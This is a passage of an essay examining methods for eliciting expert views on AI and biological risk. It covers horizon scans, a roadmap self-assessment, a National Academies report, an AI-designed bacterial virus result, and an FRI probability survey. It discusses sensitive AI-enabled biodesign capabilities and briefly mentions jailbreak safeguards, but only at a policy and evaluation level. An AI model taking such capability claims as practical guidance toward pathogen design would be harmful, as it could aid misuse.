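2. Over about three weeks, participants privately gave every issue a different score from 0 to 1,000. They also said whether they had heard of it before.
3. The organisers standardised the scores, averaged them and kept the top 41 issues.
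4. At least two participants, called cynics, researched each remaining issue.
5. At a workshop in Cambridge, the group discussed each issue for about ten minutes. Whoever had proposed it could not speak until at least three others had.
6. Participants scored each issue anonymously after discussing it, and the 20 issues with the highest average scores made the final list.

The organisers standardised the scores so that generous markers would have no more influence than strict ones. They converted each score to a z-score by subtracting that participant's average and dividing by that participant's standard deviation, which measures how widely the person's scores are spread. For example, if one participant's scores average 700 and another's average 300, both with a standard deviation of 100, an 800 from the first and a 400 from the second both become a z-score of 1.

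These rules address many of the problems with workshops. Participants can disagree with a senior colleague in their scores without anyone finding out. Making proposers wait prevents them from anchoring the discussion, and letting participants submit issues lets them set much of the agenda. However, everyone in Cambridge could still see who made which argument, and the organisers chose the participants and the criteria.

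Kemp and colleagues also secretly appointed devil's advocates. Two participants had permission to propose more speculative issues, and two others argued against the dominant view at the workshop. Four of the devil's advocates' issues reached the final 20, whereas two typical participants would together have placed about one. This result is encouraging, but two people are too few to show that the role made the difference.

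Discussion seems to have changed the results a great deal. Of the final 20 issues, 11 had been outside the top 20 in the first round, as had four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as evidence that deliberation shifted participants' views. But a random draw of 20 issues from the shortlist of 41 would also have included about 10 from outside the original top 20. Ranking in the top 20 in the first round therefore barely predicted whether a shortlisted issue would make the final list.

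At least two things besides persuasion could explain the change. Only 25 of the 38 participants attended the workshop, so a different group did the second scoring. The first scores may also have been too noisy to separate issues of similar merit. Comparing only the scores of people who took part in both rounds would remove the first problem, but it would show only that people had changed their minds. Finding out whether the new list was better would require following the issues for years.

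Noise is a real possibility, because participants in the earlier scan agreed only weakly. Wintle and colleagues measured first-round agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and obtained 0.150. They call this "substantial" and highly statistically significant. The significance means that the agreement was very unlikely to be pure chance, but it was still small. The correlation between a typical pair of participants' rankings was 0.112, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Averaging over many people removes some of the noise, so the combined ranking is more dependable than any one person's, but the 27 experts' individual rankings differed widely.

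Evidence on the Delphi method in general is mixed. Critics say it presents opinion as systematic prediction and makes people overconfident in the result. In its defence, Wintle and colleagues cite research in which it produced better forecasts and group judgements than traditional meetings. They accept that trend analysis would probably do better where an event is precisely defined and past data exist. Kemp and colleagues cite a review that found a long-running Delphi exercise in health care had made accurate predictions on 14 of 18 issues.

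The biggest drawback of the two scans for forecasting AI capabilities is that participants gave one score for plausibility, novelty and impact together. An unlikely development with enormous consequences could therefore receive the same score as a likely one of moderate importance. Kemp and colleagues considered scoring the three separately but expected this to add work for participants with little benefit. They also decided against asking participants how uncertain they were, because experts are poor at estimating this. The final list identifies issues that deserve attention, but their likelihood could only be estimated with a survey that asks for probabilities.

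### What the horizon scans expected of AI

AI had a small part in the 2017 scan, under automated tools for biological design, testing and optimisation, which participants expected to become most relevant in five to ten years. Wintle and colleagues wrote that AI-based software would automatically design and analyse experiments and instruct the technicians or robots carrying them out. They also thought that such tools would reduce the specialist skills needed to engineer biology. GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks closely match the first of these predictions and fall within the five-to-ten-year period. As with NTI's forecasts, however, nobody specified how much automation would count as success.

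The 2020 scan discussed AI most clearly under protein engineering, which participants expected to matter within five years. Kemp and colleagues pointed to large improvements in predicting protein structures with machine learning and saw a potential revolution in designing proteins for a chosen function. The panel met in October 2019, before AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the structures of about 90 percent of the proteins in its 2020 test. The panel had identified the right field early enough to be useful, since protein design was the most mature use of AI in biological design by 2023.

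Some possible applications were much more ambitious, such as a catalyst for any desired organic reaction. This has not happened, as AI-generated enzymes still often fall short of natural ones. Kemp and colleagues said only that the revolution could lead to such catalysts, so it is difficult to call them wrong.

Neither final list has an entry on language models, which now dominate discussions of AI and biology. Participants did not necessarily expect them to be unimportant, since Wintle and colleagues explain that they left out issues that were already well known, too broad or too improbable, and that the final 20 were not necessarily the most important. But the omission does show a limit of the method, because scoring rounds can only rank issues that somebody has proposed. Kemp and colleagues seem to have recognised this, since they urged future scans to involve experts from a wide range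 of technologies and suggested studying bioengineering together with AI.

### Grading a roadmap

A roadmap commits its authors to more than a horizon scan does, because it sets out what researchers should achieve and by when. In 2019, after more than three years of discussion, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium published a roadmap with milestones for 2, 5, 10 and 20 years ahead. The consortium later took the unusual step of checking the field's progress against the roadmap's first milestones.

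The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) assessed its own roadmap in *An Assessment of Short-Term Milestones in EBRC's 2019 Roadmap, Engineering Biology* (2023). A postdoctoral fellow and the director of roadmapping led the project with the industry scientist who chaired the roadmapping working group. About 75 people contributed, including some who had helped to write the roadmap. They answered surveys and attended four workshops, and the students and postdoctoral researchers among them took part in a "hackathon" on the milestones. The project team then looked for evidence in more than 300 publications and sent its drafts to contributors and consortium members for comment.

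The assessment covers progress up to 2021 and early 2022. It grades each major capability on both the 2021 milestones and the progress towards those for 2024. Counting the grades in its appendix gives the following totals:

| Theme | On or ahead of schedule | Consistent progress | Inconsistent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, making and assembling DNA | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Designing molecules, pathways and genetic circuits | 0 | 7 | 2 |
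| Engineering cells, organisms and communities | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Data, modelling and automation | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Data, modelling and automation, the theme closest to AI, did worst by a wide margin. It had met none of its 2021 milestones, one of which was software that could find a biological route to any organic molecule. One capability still received the top grade because the rules allowed that grade for good progress towards its 2024 milestones.

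The Engineering Biology Research Consortium concludes that the roadmap has so far been a useful predictor of where research would go. The good grades are weak evidence for this, because the authors had based the two-year milestones on research already under way or proposed. The failures in data and modelling are more informative, since even these short-term expectations were too optimistic. Some milestones were probably also badly chosen, since software that works for "any" molecule is a very ambitious goal for two years.

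A simple success rate would be hard to calculate. The highest grade for a milestone covers both "achieved" and "close to complete". The assessment describes one milestone, making large numbers of DNA strands accurately, as achieved and then, in the next passage, as close to complete with minor gaps. The graders also accepted a published result as evidence of progress even if only one laboratory had managed it. Some milestones had become less relevant because researchers had found another route. For example, enzymes had become a promising way to make DNA, which reduced the need to improve the older chemical method.

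The grades also understate the biggest AI success of the period, AlphaFold 2. It transformed the prediction of protein structures, but the capability that includes this work received only the middle grade because the roadmap had combined protein structures with RNA structures, larger molecular complexes and the effects of mutations. A separate milestone for protein structures would have shown how far the field had moved ahead of expectations.

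Contributors blamed the slow progress in data and modelling on a lack of shared computing infrastructure, accepted standards and accessible data. Participants at the UK symposium in 2026 had much the same complaints. The roadmap had expected universities and companies to have a robust system for discussing their data needs by 2021. Boucsein reports that five years later it was often still unclear what "AI-ready data" would look like in engineering biology.

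## Expert committees and peer review

Workshop reports can record that participants disagreed, but the members of a consensus committee have to find wording they all accept. This gives a government a single answer but may hide how much the members argued over it.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private institution that produces many such reports. Congress chartered the oldest of the three in 1863 to advise the country on science. The Academies' 2025 report on biological AI tools, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, is a useful example because they publish their rules, the committee members' biographies and the reviewers' names. The committee also made a claim about AI-designed viruses that researchers tested within months.

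### From the question to the signed report

Each study starts with a statement of task, which lists the questions the committee must answer. According to the National Academy of Engineering, staff and board members write it with the sponsor, and a governing committee has to approve it. The governing committee often changes the task and occasionally turns a study down.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for the National Academies study, and the Department of Defense sponsored it. The National Academies had to assess how AI could increase biosecurity risks, how it could reduce them, and what might follow from training AI on biological data that the government owns or funds. The task was limited to threats that spread between hosts and could cause an epidemic or pandemic. The committee also chose to examine local threats, so its report covers toxins.

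Sponsors can influence a study at this stage. The National Academies' agenda for June 2024, published as *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024), allotted 25 minutes for officials from the National Security Council and the Department of Defense to explain what they wanted and half an hour for discussion with the committee members. The officials asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks. Once a committee has started writing, sponsors may not suggest changes to the report.

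The National Academies look for a range of expertise and opinion when they choose committee members. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) excludes anyone with a financial interest that the committee's work could directly and predictably affect. The Academies can make an exception if they cannot find another available person with the same expertise, but must disclose the conflict. People with strong opinions can serve if they are willing to change their minds, although the Academies may need to add members who disagree with them. A process chart reproduced by the EPA (2016) shows that the public can comment on a provisional committee before the Academies approve it.

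The 12 members of the AI committee included virologists, computer scientists and biosecurity specialists. According to the National Academies, several had ties to companies with an interest in the subject: one was the chief scientific officer of Ginkgo Bioworks, another was a senior director at Microsoft, and a third ran Google DeepMind's tests of whether LLMs could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These members added to the committee's knowledge of the technology. But the committee recommended public–private partnerships to produce training data, which might well benefit a company like Ginkgo that sells laboratory services.

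Three of the 12 committee members had also worked on the Academies' 2018 study of synthetic biology and biodefence, including Michael Imperiale, who chaired that committee and co-chaired this one. The new committee was asked to build on the 2018 study and adopted its framework for assessing threats. The returning members helped with continuity, but they may have been less likely to ask whether the framework suited AI. The computer scientist Regina Barzilay resigned from the committee in October 2024, and the Academies' notice gives no reason.

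Disclosure rules only work if people follow them. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the Academies agreed to review their conflict-of-interest policies after complaints about two reports, on pain relief and genetically modified organisms, whose authors' industry ties were not clear to readers. In a letter about another committee, which reported on alleged overcharging by drug companies, the campaign group POGO (2021) counted, among 14 members, two with disclosed conflicts and seven with undisclosed ties.

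The AI committee heard from 21 speakers at three public meetings between August and October 2024. They included David Baker and John Jumper, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on protein design and structure prediction. The committee also reviewed the literature and commissioned a background paper on AI models from Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute. It did not use classified information.

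Readers can trace some of this evidence much more easily than evidence from the interview studies. For example, the National Academies wrote that AI had sped up vaccine researchers' design work, but that the researchers still considered extensive laboratory testing essential. A footnote names the two speakers and gives the date they addressed the committee.

The members then discussed their findings in private. The Academies publish brief summaries of closed meetings, including who attended, but keep the drafts confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether a cautious sentence reflects what all 12 members thought or the most that one reluctant member would accept.

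### What reviewers had to check

Nine specialists reviewed the draft of the AI report. The committee sees reviewers' comments during the review, but the Academies withhold the reviewers' names until they publish them with the report. Committee members must respond to the comments in writing but do not have to agree with them. Outside arbiters, of whom the AI report had two, then decide whether the response is adequate and can suggest further revisions. This is more demanding than asking a few colleagues for comments, because the committee cannot quietly ignore an objection.

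Under the National Academies' guidelines, reviewers judge a report by whether its evidence and arguments are sound, not by whether they agree with its findings. They also check that the committee has answered the whole task without going beyond it, acknowledged uncertainty, and said when a conclusion rests mainly on the members' collective opinion. Reviewers should therefore notice an unsupported claim or a missing counterargument, but the guidelines do not require them to judge whether the right people were on the committee.

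The nine reviewers did not see the final draft, and the Academies did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Readers can infer from the reviewers' names that the committee received competent criticism, but not that the reviewers were satisfied with the result. One reviewer sat on one of the three Academies boards responsible for the study, so "independent" here means only independent of the committee. The comments stay confidential after publication, which may make reviewers more candid but prevents readers from seeing which objections the committee rejected.

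Reviewers cannot keep a report current either. The National Academies published this report in March 2025, five months after the last public meeting. In it, they cite 2024 research showing that LLMs could not reason well, but note that LLM reasoning was improving. GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo have since made that assessment outdated. The Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* rules out revising a published report when the science changes, apart from rare minor corrections soon after publication, but allows a new study of the same subject.

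### Three judgements about AI design

The committee examined capability uplift (ΔAI), its term for what AI adds to what people could already do. It considered three design problems of increasing difficulty and reached a different judgement on each.

The committee was most confident about individual molecules. Available tools could design proteins and other simple biomolecules, including toxins, but the committee expected any harm from a toxin to be local because toxins do not reproduce and spread. Even for molecules, the tools had trouble satisfying many requirements at once. A useful drug, for instance, must be possible to manufacture, reach the right part of the body and act on its target without affecting much else.

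The committee was more doubtful about changes to existing organisms. The National Academies say that tools "may be capable" of modelling very specific features related to virulence, the severity of the disease that a pathogen causes. This claim is hard to contradict, because "may" allows for both tools that can do this and tools that cannot. The committee was clearer about the obstacles. Such traits usually depend on many parts of an organism and on its host and environment, and scientists do not understand these interactions well enough to model them accurately.

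The committee was firmest about whole self-replicating systems such as viruses, which it said no available tool could design from scratch. It mainly blamed a lack of suitable data. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and its developers could train it on about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out over decades. Scientists have shared more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but for most of them nobody has measured how that variant behaves, so a model has few examples from which to learn how a virus's genome affects its behavior.

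The committee also argued from chaos theory that the evolution of viruses might remain unpredictable even with the best AI. This argument is about how a virus would change over time rather than whether a new genome would function, so it is a weaker argument against AI design than the committee's point that people still have to build and test each design.

The committee gave no probabilities for its three judgements and no dates by which they might change. Instead, it listed developments to watch for, such as models that predict transmissibility accurately or automated laboratories that need much less human work. It also recommended an "if–then" strategy, under which the government would reassess the risk if particular datasets or capabilities appeared.

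### The bacterial virus result

In September 2025, six months after the report came out, a team led by Hie released a preprint describing 302 bacterial viruses it had designed with the genome model Evo, 16 of which were viable. The committee had consulted Hie but did not anticipate how soon such a result would come.

Hie's team relied heavily on natural genomes. Evo had already been trained on a very large collection of them, and the team trained it further on viruses related to the template, a small, well-studied bacterial virus. But Evo generated whole genomes rather than a few changes to the template, and the team reported that the viable viruses differed substantially from known ones.

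Whether this contradicts the committee depends on which of its statements one reads, since the report contains several versions of the claim.

| What the committee claimed | After the bacterial virus result |
|---|---|
| Tools cannot be used to design from scratch and build replicating agents with epidemic or pandemic potential (formal conclusion) | Left standing |
| No available tool can design a virus from scratch (summary) | Left standing only on a narrow reading of "from scratch" |
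| No known datasets could train a model to do so (summary) | Narrowed to more complex viruses and to designs without a template |
| AI has not overcome any hurdle beyond designing molecules (caption to a diagram) | Out of date |

The formal conclusion still holds because a virus that infects only bacteria cannot cause a human epidemic. It closely follows the statement of task, which was about threats on that scale. The sentence in the summary is not limited to such threats. Someone who read only the summary would probably have concluded that AI could not produce the genome of any working virus, which was no longer true by the autumn.

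The committee could fairly reply that it used the term "de novo", which the report defines elsewhere as design "without a preexisting example" and distinguishes from design based on a single reference. Hie's team had a reference and many related examples, so the viruses were not de novo designs by that definition. But the definition appears in a discussion of future tools, not beside the claim in the summary, which the Academies specifically ask reviewers to check for clarity. Either nobody raised the difference in wording, or the committee was not persuaded to remove it.

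The word "available" causes another difficulty. The first version of Evo had been public since 2024, so one of the main components already existed while the committee was writing, but nobody had yet given it the additional training and tested the results. When experts are asked what current tools can do, they can only report what people have done with them so far, so a capability may be one project away without anyone being able to tell.

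The result also weakens one of the committee's reasons. The committee doubted that the available viral sequences would be enough to train a model to design new viruses, because training would also require data on which sequences produce which traits. For one small bacterial virus, sequences and a template were enough to produce some working genomes. But the committee was mainly concerned with traits such as transmissibility between people, and Hie's team did not test whether AI can predict those.

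Most of the candidates failed, which supports the committee's view that AI does not remove the need for laboratory testing. The committee had described the same pattern in research on the harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Researchers have unusually good data on these viruses, but they still use AI to suggest many variants and then test repeatedly to find the useful ones.

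The result narrowed the committee's claim without refuting it. The "if–then" strategy has held up better than the unqualified statement in the summary. In one of the committee's examples, the government should assess the risk of weapons development if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" (one able to copy itself). A 5% success rate may not count as predictable, but a government following that advice would at least have had a reason to reassess the risk. The National Academies have since asked a new committee on vaccines and other medical countermeasures to assess current and emerging AI models.

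### Other kinds of review

Carter and colleagues chose their own reviewers for NTI's 2023 report and named them. Specialists chosen this way can correct technical mistakes and point out missing research, and readers can see which fields they came from. The reviewers could also have noticed that the report used the same success rate for protein design in two different senses. However, authors may pick people who already share their outlook, and without an arbiter they can ignore any comment they dislike. Reviewers who have not seen the interview notes also cannot tell whether "several experts" is an accurate count, or whether different interviewees would have given different answers.

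NTI sends drafts of its horizon scans to a standing working group. Members who have read earlier editions can more easily notice when a forecast has changed. They might ask, for example, why the expected timing of closed-loop systems differed between NTI's two scans. A standing group can also respond quickly, which is useful when new models appear every month. Over time, though, its members may start to share the authors' assumptions. If they also belong to the same professional networks as the interviewees, they may not notice that the interviews left out a school of thought.

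Participants in the UK symposium reviewed the report on it. They are the best people to catch a misquotation, an omitted disagreement or a tentative suggestion reported as a recommendation. They are much less likely to object to the choice of participants or to an agenda built around data, since they accepted the invitation and spent two days working within that agenda. Nobody asked for reviews from people who had not attended, who might have raised these objections.

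The National Academies use outside reviewers even for workshop reports, though the criteria differ from those for committee reports. Reviewers are asked whether the text accurately reflects the discussion, attributes each opinion to one or more individuals, and avoids statements that readers could mistake for a consensus. Boucsein's quotations from "a participant" might not have met the attribution criterion, and the Federation of American Scientists might have had to soften its heading about AI lowering barriers. However, reviewers who did not attend a workshop need a recording or good notes to check what people said.

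In journal review, an editor chooses the reviewers, who are usually anonymous. The editor can refuse to publish the paper, so authors have a strong reason to answer criticism. Journal reviewers are particularly useful for checking methods and statistics. A reviewer could have found the reversed figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper in a few minutes by comparing the percentages with the table, and could also have asked for a second person to code the interviews.

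Journal reviewers still miss errors. Wintle and colleagues' horizon scan, published in *eLife*, described weak agreement among participants as "substantial". Reviewers can ask how the authors recruited their experts, but they rarely know who declined an invitation or whom the authors never considered. They also see a study only after the experts have given their answers, when it is too late to change the panel or the questions. In a fast-moving field, the systems a study describes may already have been replaced by the time reviewers suggest improvements.

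Reviewers of a study's plan could do more about a biased panel. Before the first interview or meeting, they could compare the proposed experts with a list of relevant disciplines, employers and opinions, and ask the organisers to fill the gaps. The Academies come closest to this by inviting public comment on provisional committees.

Reviewers cannot verify a forecast, but they can ask what evidence would show that it was wrong. In the Academies' example of a model that could "predictably" generate a virus, a reviewer could have asked what proportion of attempts would have to produce a working genome. The 16 successes in 302 attempts would have fallen short of a one-in-ten threshold but would have passed a threshold of one in a hundred and triggered the assessment.

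## Surveys that ask experts for probabilities

Readers of the National Academies report have to guess how much doubt a phrase like "may be capable" expresses. In a probability survey, participants give numbers, which analysts can compare, track over time and use in calculations. However, a number can make an expert seem more certain than they are, and the headline figure can change severalfold depending on how the organisers combine the answers.

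### Turning a judgement into a number

A forecasting question needs an event, a deadline and a resolution rule, which sets out who will decide the outcome and on what evidence. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* covers pandemics and comparable outbreaks in animals or plants before 1 January 2030. The organisers will look for declarations from a list of sources, or a credible admission from whoever engineered the pathogen. Since forensic evidence may never be conclusive, they will accept that people caused the outbreak if reputable sources find this highly likely. Forecasters therefore have to predict what investigators will conclude as well as what will happen, because the answer would probably be "no" if a pathogen escaped from a laboratory and nobody could trace it.

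For an event that either happens or doesn't, one probability is enough. For a quantity, organisers usually ask for quantiles, which are values that the true figure has a stated chance of falling below. Suppose they ask a protein engineer how many of 100 AI-designed enzyme variants will outperform the original. The engineer might give a 5th percentile of 4, a median of 15 and a 95th percentile of 50. This means a 5% chance that fewer than 4 variants will succeed, an even chance of more or fewer than 15, and a 5% chance of more than 50. The range from 4 to 50 is the engineer's 90% range. An expert is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so over many such questions, about nine in ten true values should fall inside a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges.

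The organisers then have to combine the experts' answers. For example, five experts might estimate the yearly probability of some disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is the middle answer, the arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of their product. The last column below shows the results if the most worried expert says 50% instead of 10%.

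| Rule | Combined estimate | If the highest answer were 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.31% | 0.43% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | 10.3% |

A newspaper could accurately report that experts expect this disaster about once in 330 years or about once in 44 years, depending on how their answers are combined. If a government thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, it should use the arithmetic mean of 2.3%, of which the 10% answer alone contributes two percentage points. But one careless answer could then determine national policy. The median protects against this by ignoring how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, even when the person who gave one of them knows something the others don't. The geometric mean gives very low answers as much influence as very high ones, and a single answer of zero reduces it to zero. With only five experts,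 it would be better to publish all five answers.

Averaging experts' quantiles can also mislead. If one expert's 90% range for the enzyme question is 5 to 15 and another's is 65 to 85, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 35 to 50, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combining their full probability distributions instead gives a range of roughly 5 to 85 with a gap in the middle, which represents the disagreement much better. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) criticise averaging quantiles and found that it causes larger prediction errors when all experts have equal weight than when the better-performing experts count for more.

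### Cooke's classical model and SHELF

Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, is the best-known way to give some experts more weight than others. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that, without other data, organisers have nothing to check the experts' answers against. The classical model addresses this by asking experts calibration questions from the same field as well as the target questions, which nobody can check yet. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the organisers do or soon will.

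Each expert receives two scores. The calibration score, also called statistical accuracy, measures how well the expert's probabilities fit the true answers. An expert who gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile divides the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The organisers compare these expected shares (p) with the observed shares (s) over N questions by calculating

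2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals.

The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

For example, suppose expert A answers ten calibration questions and the four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. This is close to ideal, and A's calibration score is about 0.83. Expert B's intervals contain 2, 3, 3 and 2, so four true values fall outside B's 90% ranges when about one would be expected, and B's score is about 0.10.

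The second score measures information, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. Without it, experts could protect themselves by giving uselessly wide ranges. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes how the two scores combine into an overall score that determines the expert's weight. In the usual version, the organisers multiply them. If B's information score is 2 and A's is 1, the products are about 0.20 for B and 0.83 for A, so A receives about 80% of the weight. B regains some influence by giving narrower ranges, but not enough to make up for poor calibration.

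Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding, and it would be especially so for AI and biology. For calibration questions, organisers could ask protein engineers about an experiment whose results are unpublished, or AI researchers about next quarter's test scores. Calibration questions for a human-caused epidemic are much harder to write. An expert's success at predicting enzyme activity is little evidence that they can predict what terrorists will do, and Morgan's warning about forecasts of human behaviour also applies.

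The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, relies on discussion instead of scores. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it, and Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes how a facilitator guides a group as its members share information and work towards a consensus. A typical exercise has the following stages:

1. The organisers compile a dossier of the relevant evidence, so that the experts start from the same facts.
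2. They train the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities and give them a practice question.
3. Each expert privately makes a judgement. Experts may give values that divide the possibilities into three or four equally likely parts, or use the "roulette" method, in which they spread a fixed number of chips over a grid to show where they think the answer lies.
4. The facilitator shows the group the individual judgements, and the experts explain their differences.
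5. The group agrees on a single probability distribution.

The first two stages also appear in NICE DSU's *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*, which adapts SHELF for estimating how long patients will live after a treatment. For the last stage, O'Hagan (2023), in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, has the experts agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, rather than on what they personally believe. This makes a joint answer possible when two experts remain far apart, because the observer could give weight to both. But a group in a SHELF session can still defer to its most senior member, and the outcome depends a lot on the facilitator. The SHELF website optimistically claims that an untrained person should be able to run a competent session by carefully following the documentation.

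Organisers can choose from other protocols. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five for use in health care, including Cooke's, SHELF, a modified Delphi and IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

The main surveys on AI and biology appear to have used neither Cooke's model nor SHELF. Their organisers mostly report medians in which each participant counts equally. The closest use of a formal protocol is in cybersecurity, where Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps attackers in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They intend their method to cover biological weapons too, but have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks.

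Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried something similar to Cooke's idea in a survey linked to the bench trial with novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, ranked 77 forecasters by their accuracy on 12 questions whose answers had become known. The median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the 15 most accurate forecasters. Cooke would have given those 15 different weights, whereas Parry and colleagues only separated them from everyone else, at a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. Accuracy on those 12 questions is also weak evidence of skill in predicting outbreaks, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better.

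### The July 2025 survey

FRI published its main study of AI and biological risk in July 2025, and called it the largest study ever of expert opinion on whether LLMs might enable people to use biological weapons. The study surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

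The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. About 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only in biosecurity, and 17% only in laboratory biology. Most had doctorates. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

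The forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reports that FRI approached 1,500 experts, telling them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and only 46 (3%) finished. The post concludes that the results should not change readers' opinions much. This caution is reasonable, since people who already think the subject is important are probably more willing to spend that long on it. Some sceptics may also have been keen to take part, so the direction of any bias is uncertain. The post favours a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity specialists took part. That rate is much higher, but the organisers' choice of whom to invite can introduce as much bias as self-selection by volunteers.

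FRI asked participants for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then described 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached a given level of capability by early 2026, and asked for the probability again under each. In one, LLMs matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. In others, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus. FRI also asked how safeguards would change the risk in the influenza scenarios.

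The experts' medians include these:

| What the experts assumed | Median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| LLMs match the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

Several other scenarios produced increases similar to the one for the virology test, and the superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'. By contrast, Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophes than biorisk experts did. The exception was a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen, for which the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%.

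For AI models, the safeguards were protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a requirement that developers keep the most capable models proprietary. For DNA orders, the law would require companies that make genetic material to screen both customers and orders. The list of key findings in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* omits the requirement to keep models proprietary, but the later text and chart include it. This omission matters for policy because restricting open models would burden researchers more than adding protections to closed ones.

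Together, the safeguards removed about nine tenths of the extra risk in the influenza scenario. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, though it is sometimes compared with the 1.5% from the virology test, as in TIME's account. The experts assumed that the safeguards were in place, so their answers do not show how likely governments are to adopt them or how well companies would comply.

FRI describes these results as what "the median expert thinks", but the expert with the middle answer to one question can be near the top or bottom on the next. The median can therefore rise fivefold even if many experts expect no change and many others expect a twentyfold increase. To find the typical increase, analysts would have to calculate the ratio of each expert's two answers and then take the median of those ratios.

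### Why a conditional forecast does not estimate a cause

The 1.5% is the experts' estimate of the risk in a future where LLMs do very well on a virology test. The 1.2 percentage point difference between this and the 0.3% estimate may not all be caused by the capability itself, because a future in which LLMs reach that level by early 2026 would probably differ in other ways too. AI would be progressing faster than most experts expected, biological AI tools and laboratory automation might be further ahead, and many more people might be using them.

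A forecast of epidemic risk conditional on an AI capability can be much higher than the unconditional forecast, even if the capability has no effect on the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI develops quickly, in which case the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.5%, and a 90% chance that it develops slowly, in which case the risk is 0.2%. The overall risk is then 0.33%. Suppose also that LLMs pass a virology test in 90% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones, and that passing does not itself change the risk. If LLMs pass, the probability of a fast future rises to 50% and the risk estimate rises to 0.85%, more than two and a half times the original.

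The real experts presumably did think that LLMs could help somebody cause an epidemic, so part of the increase reflects a causal belief, but we can't tell from these answers how large that part is. The estimates for safeguards have the same problem. A country that requires companies to screen DNA orders may also have better disease surveillance and more attentive police, and an expert who imagines such a country will give a lower risk for all of these reasons. FRI could have come closer to a causal estimate by asking participants to imagine two futures that are identical except for the capability or the safeguard, though the answers would still have been judgements about cause and effect rather than measurements.

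TIME headlined its story "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts' forecast was conditional on AI matching the virologists on the test. After the survey, FRI and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so, and TIME then applied the forecast to the present. The story also attributes the figures to "the average survey respondent", although they are medians. As with the five invented answers, the arithmetic average could be several times higher.

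The experts were not logically required to raise their estimates fivefold when they heard about o3. An expert who gave exactly 0.3% and 1.5% must have thought there was at most a 20% chance of LLMs passing the test in time, because a higher chance would have put the overall risk above 0.3%. On learning that an LLM has passed, this expert has to revise something. The expert could accept 1.5% as the new risk, or could decide that the test was easier or less closely related to laboratory work than it had seemed, and keep an estimate near 0.3%.

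Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, told TIME that near-term AI capabilities could meaningfully increase the risk, and the institute planned to question the same experts again. In the meantime, Parry and colleagues' survey provides weak evidence that many forecasters did not adopt the higher figure. They began work on it in August 2025 or later, months after the o3 result, and still obtained a median of 0.3%. The evidence is weak because they surveyed a different mix of people and also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage without killing 100,000 people.

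### How far apart the experts are

A median does not measure the spread of the answers. The black lines on FRI's charts are 95% confidence intervals for the median. They indicate how much the median might have changed if FRI had recruited a different sample of similar people, not how widely the answers varied. With 46 answers, such an interval typically runs from about the 17th lowest to the 17th highest, so its ends would stay the same even if the 16 lowest answers were all one in a million and the 16 highest were all 50%.

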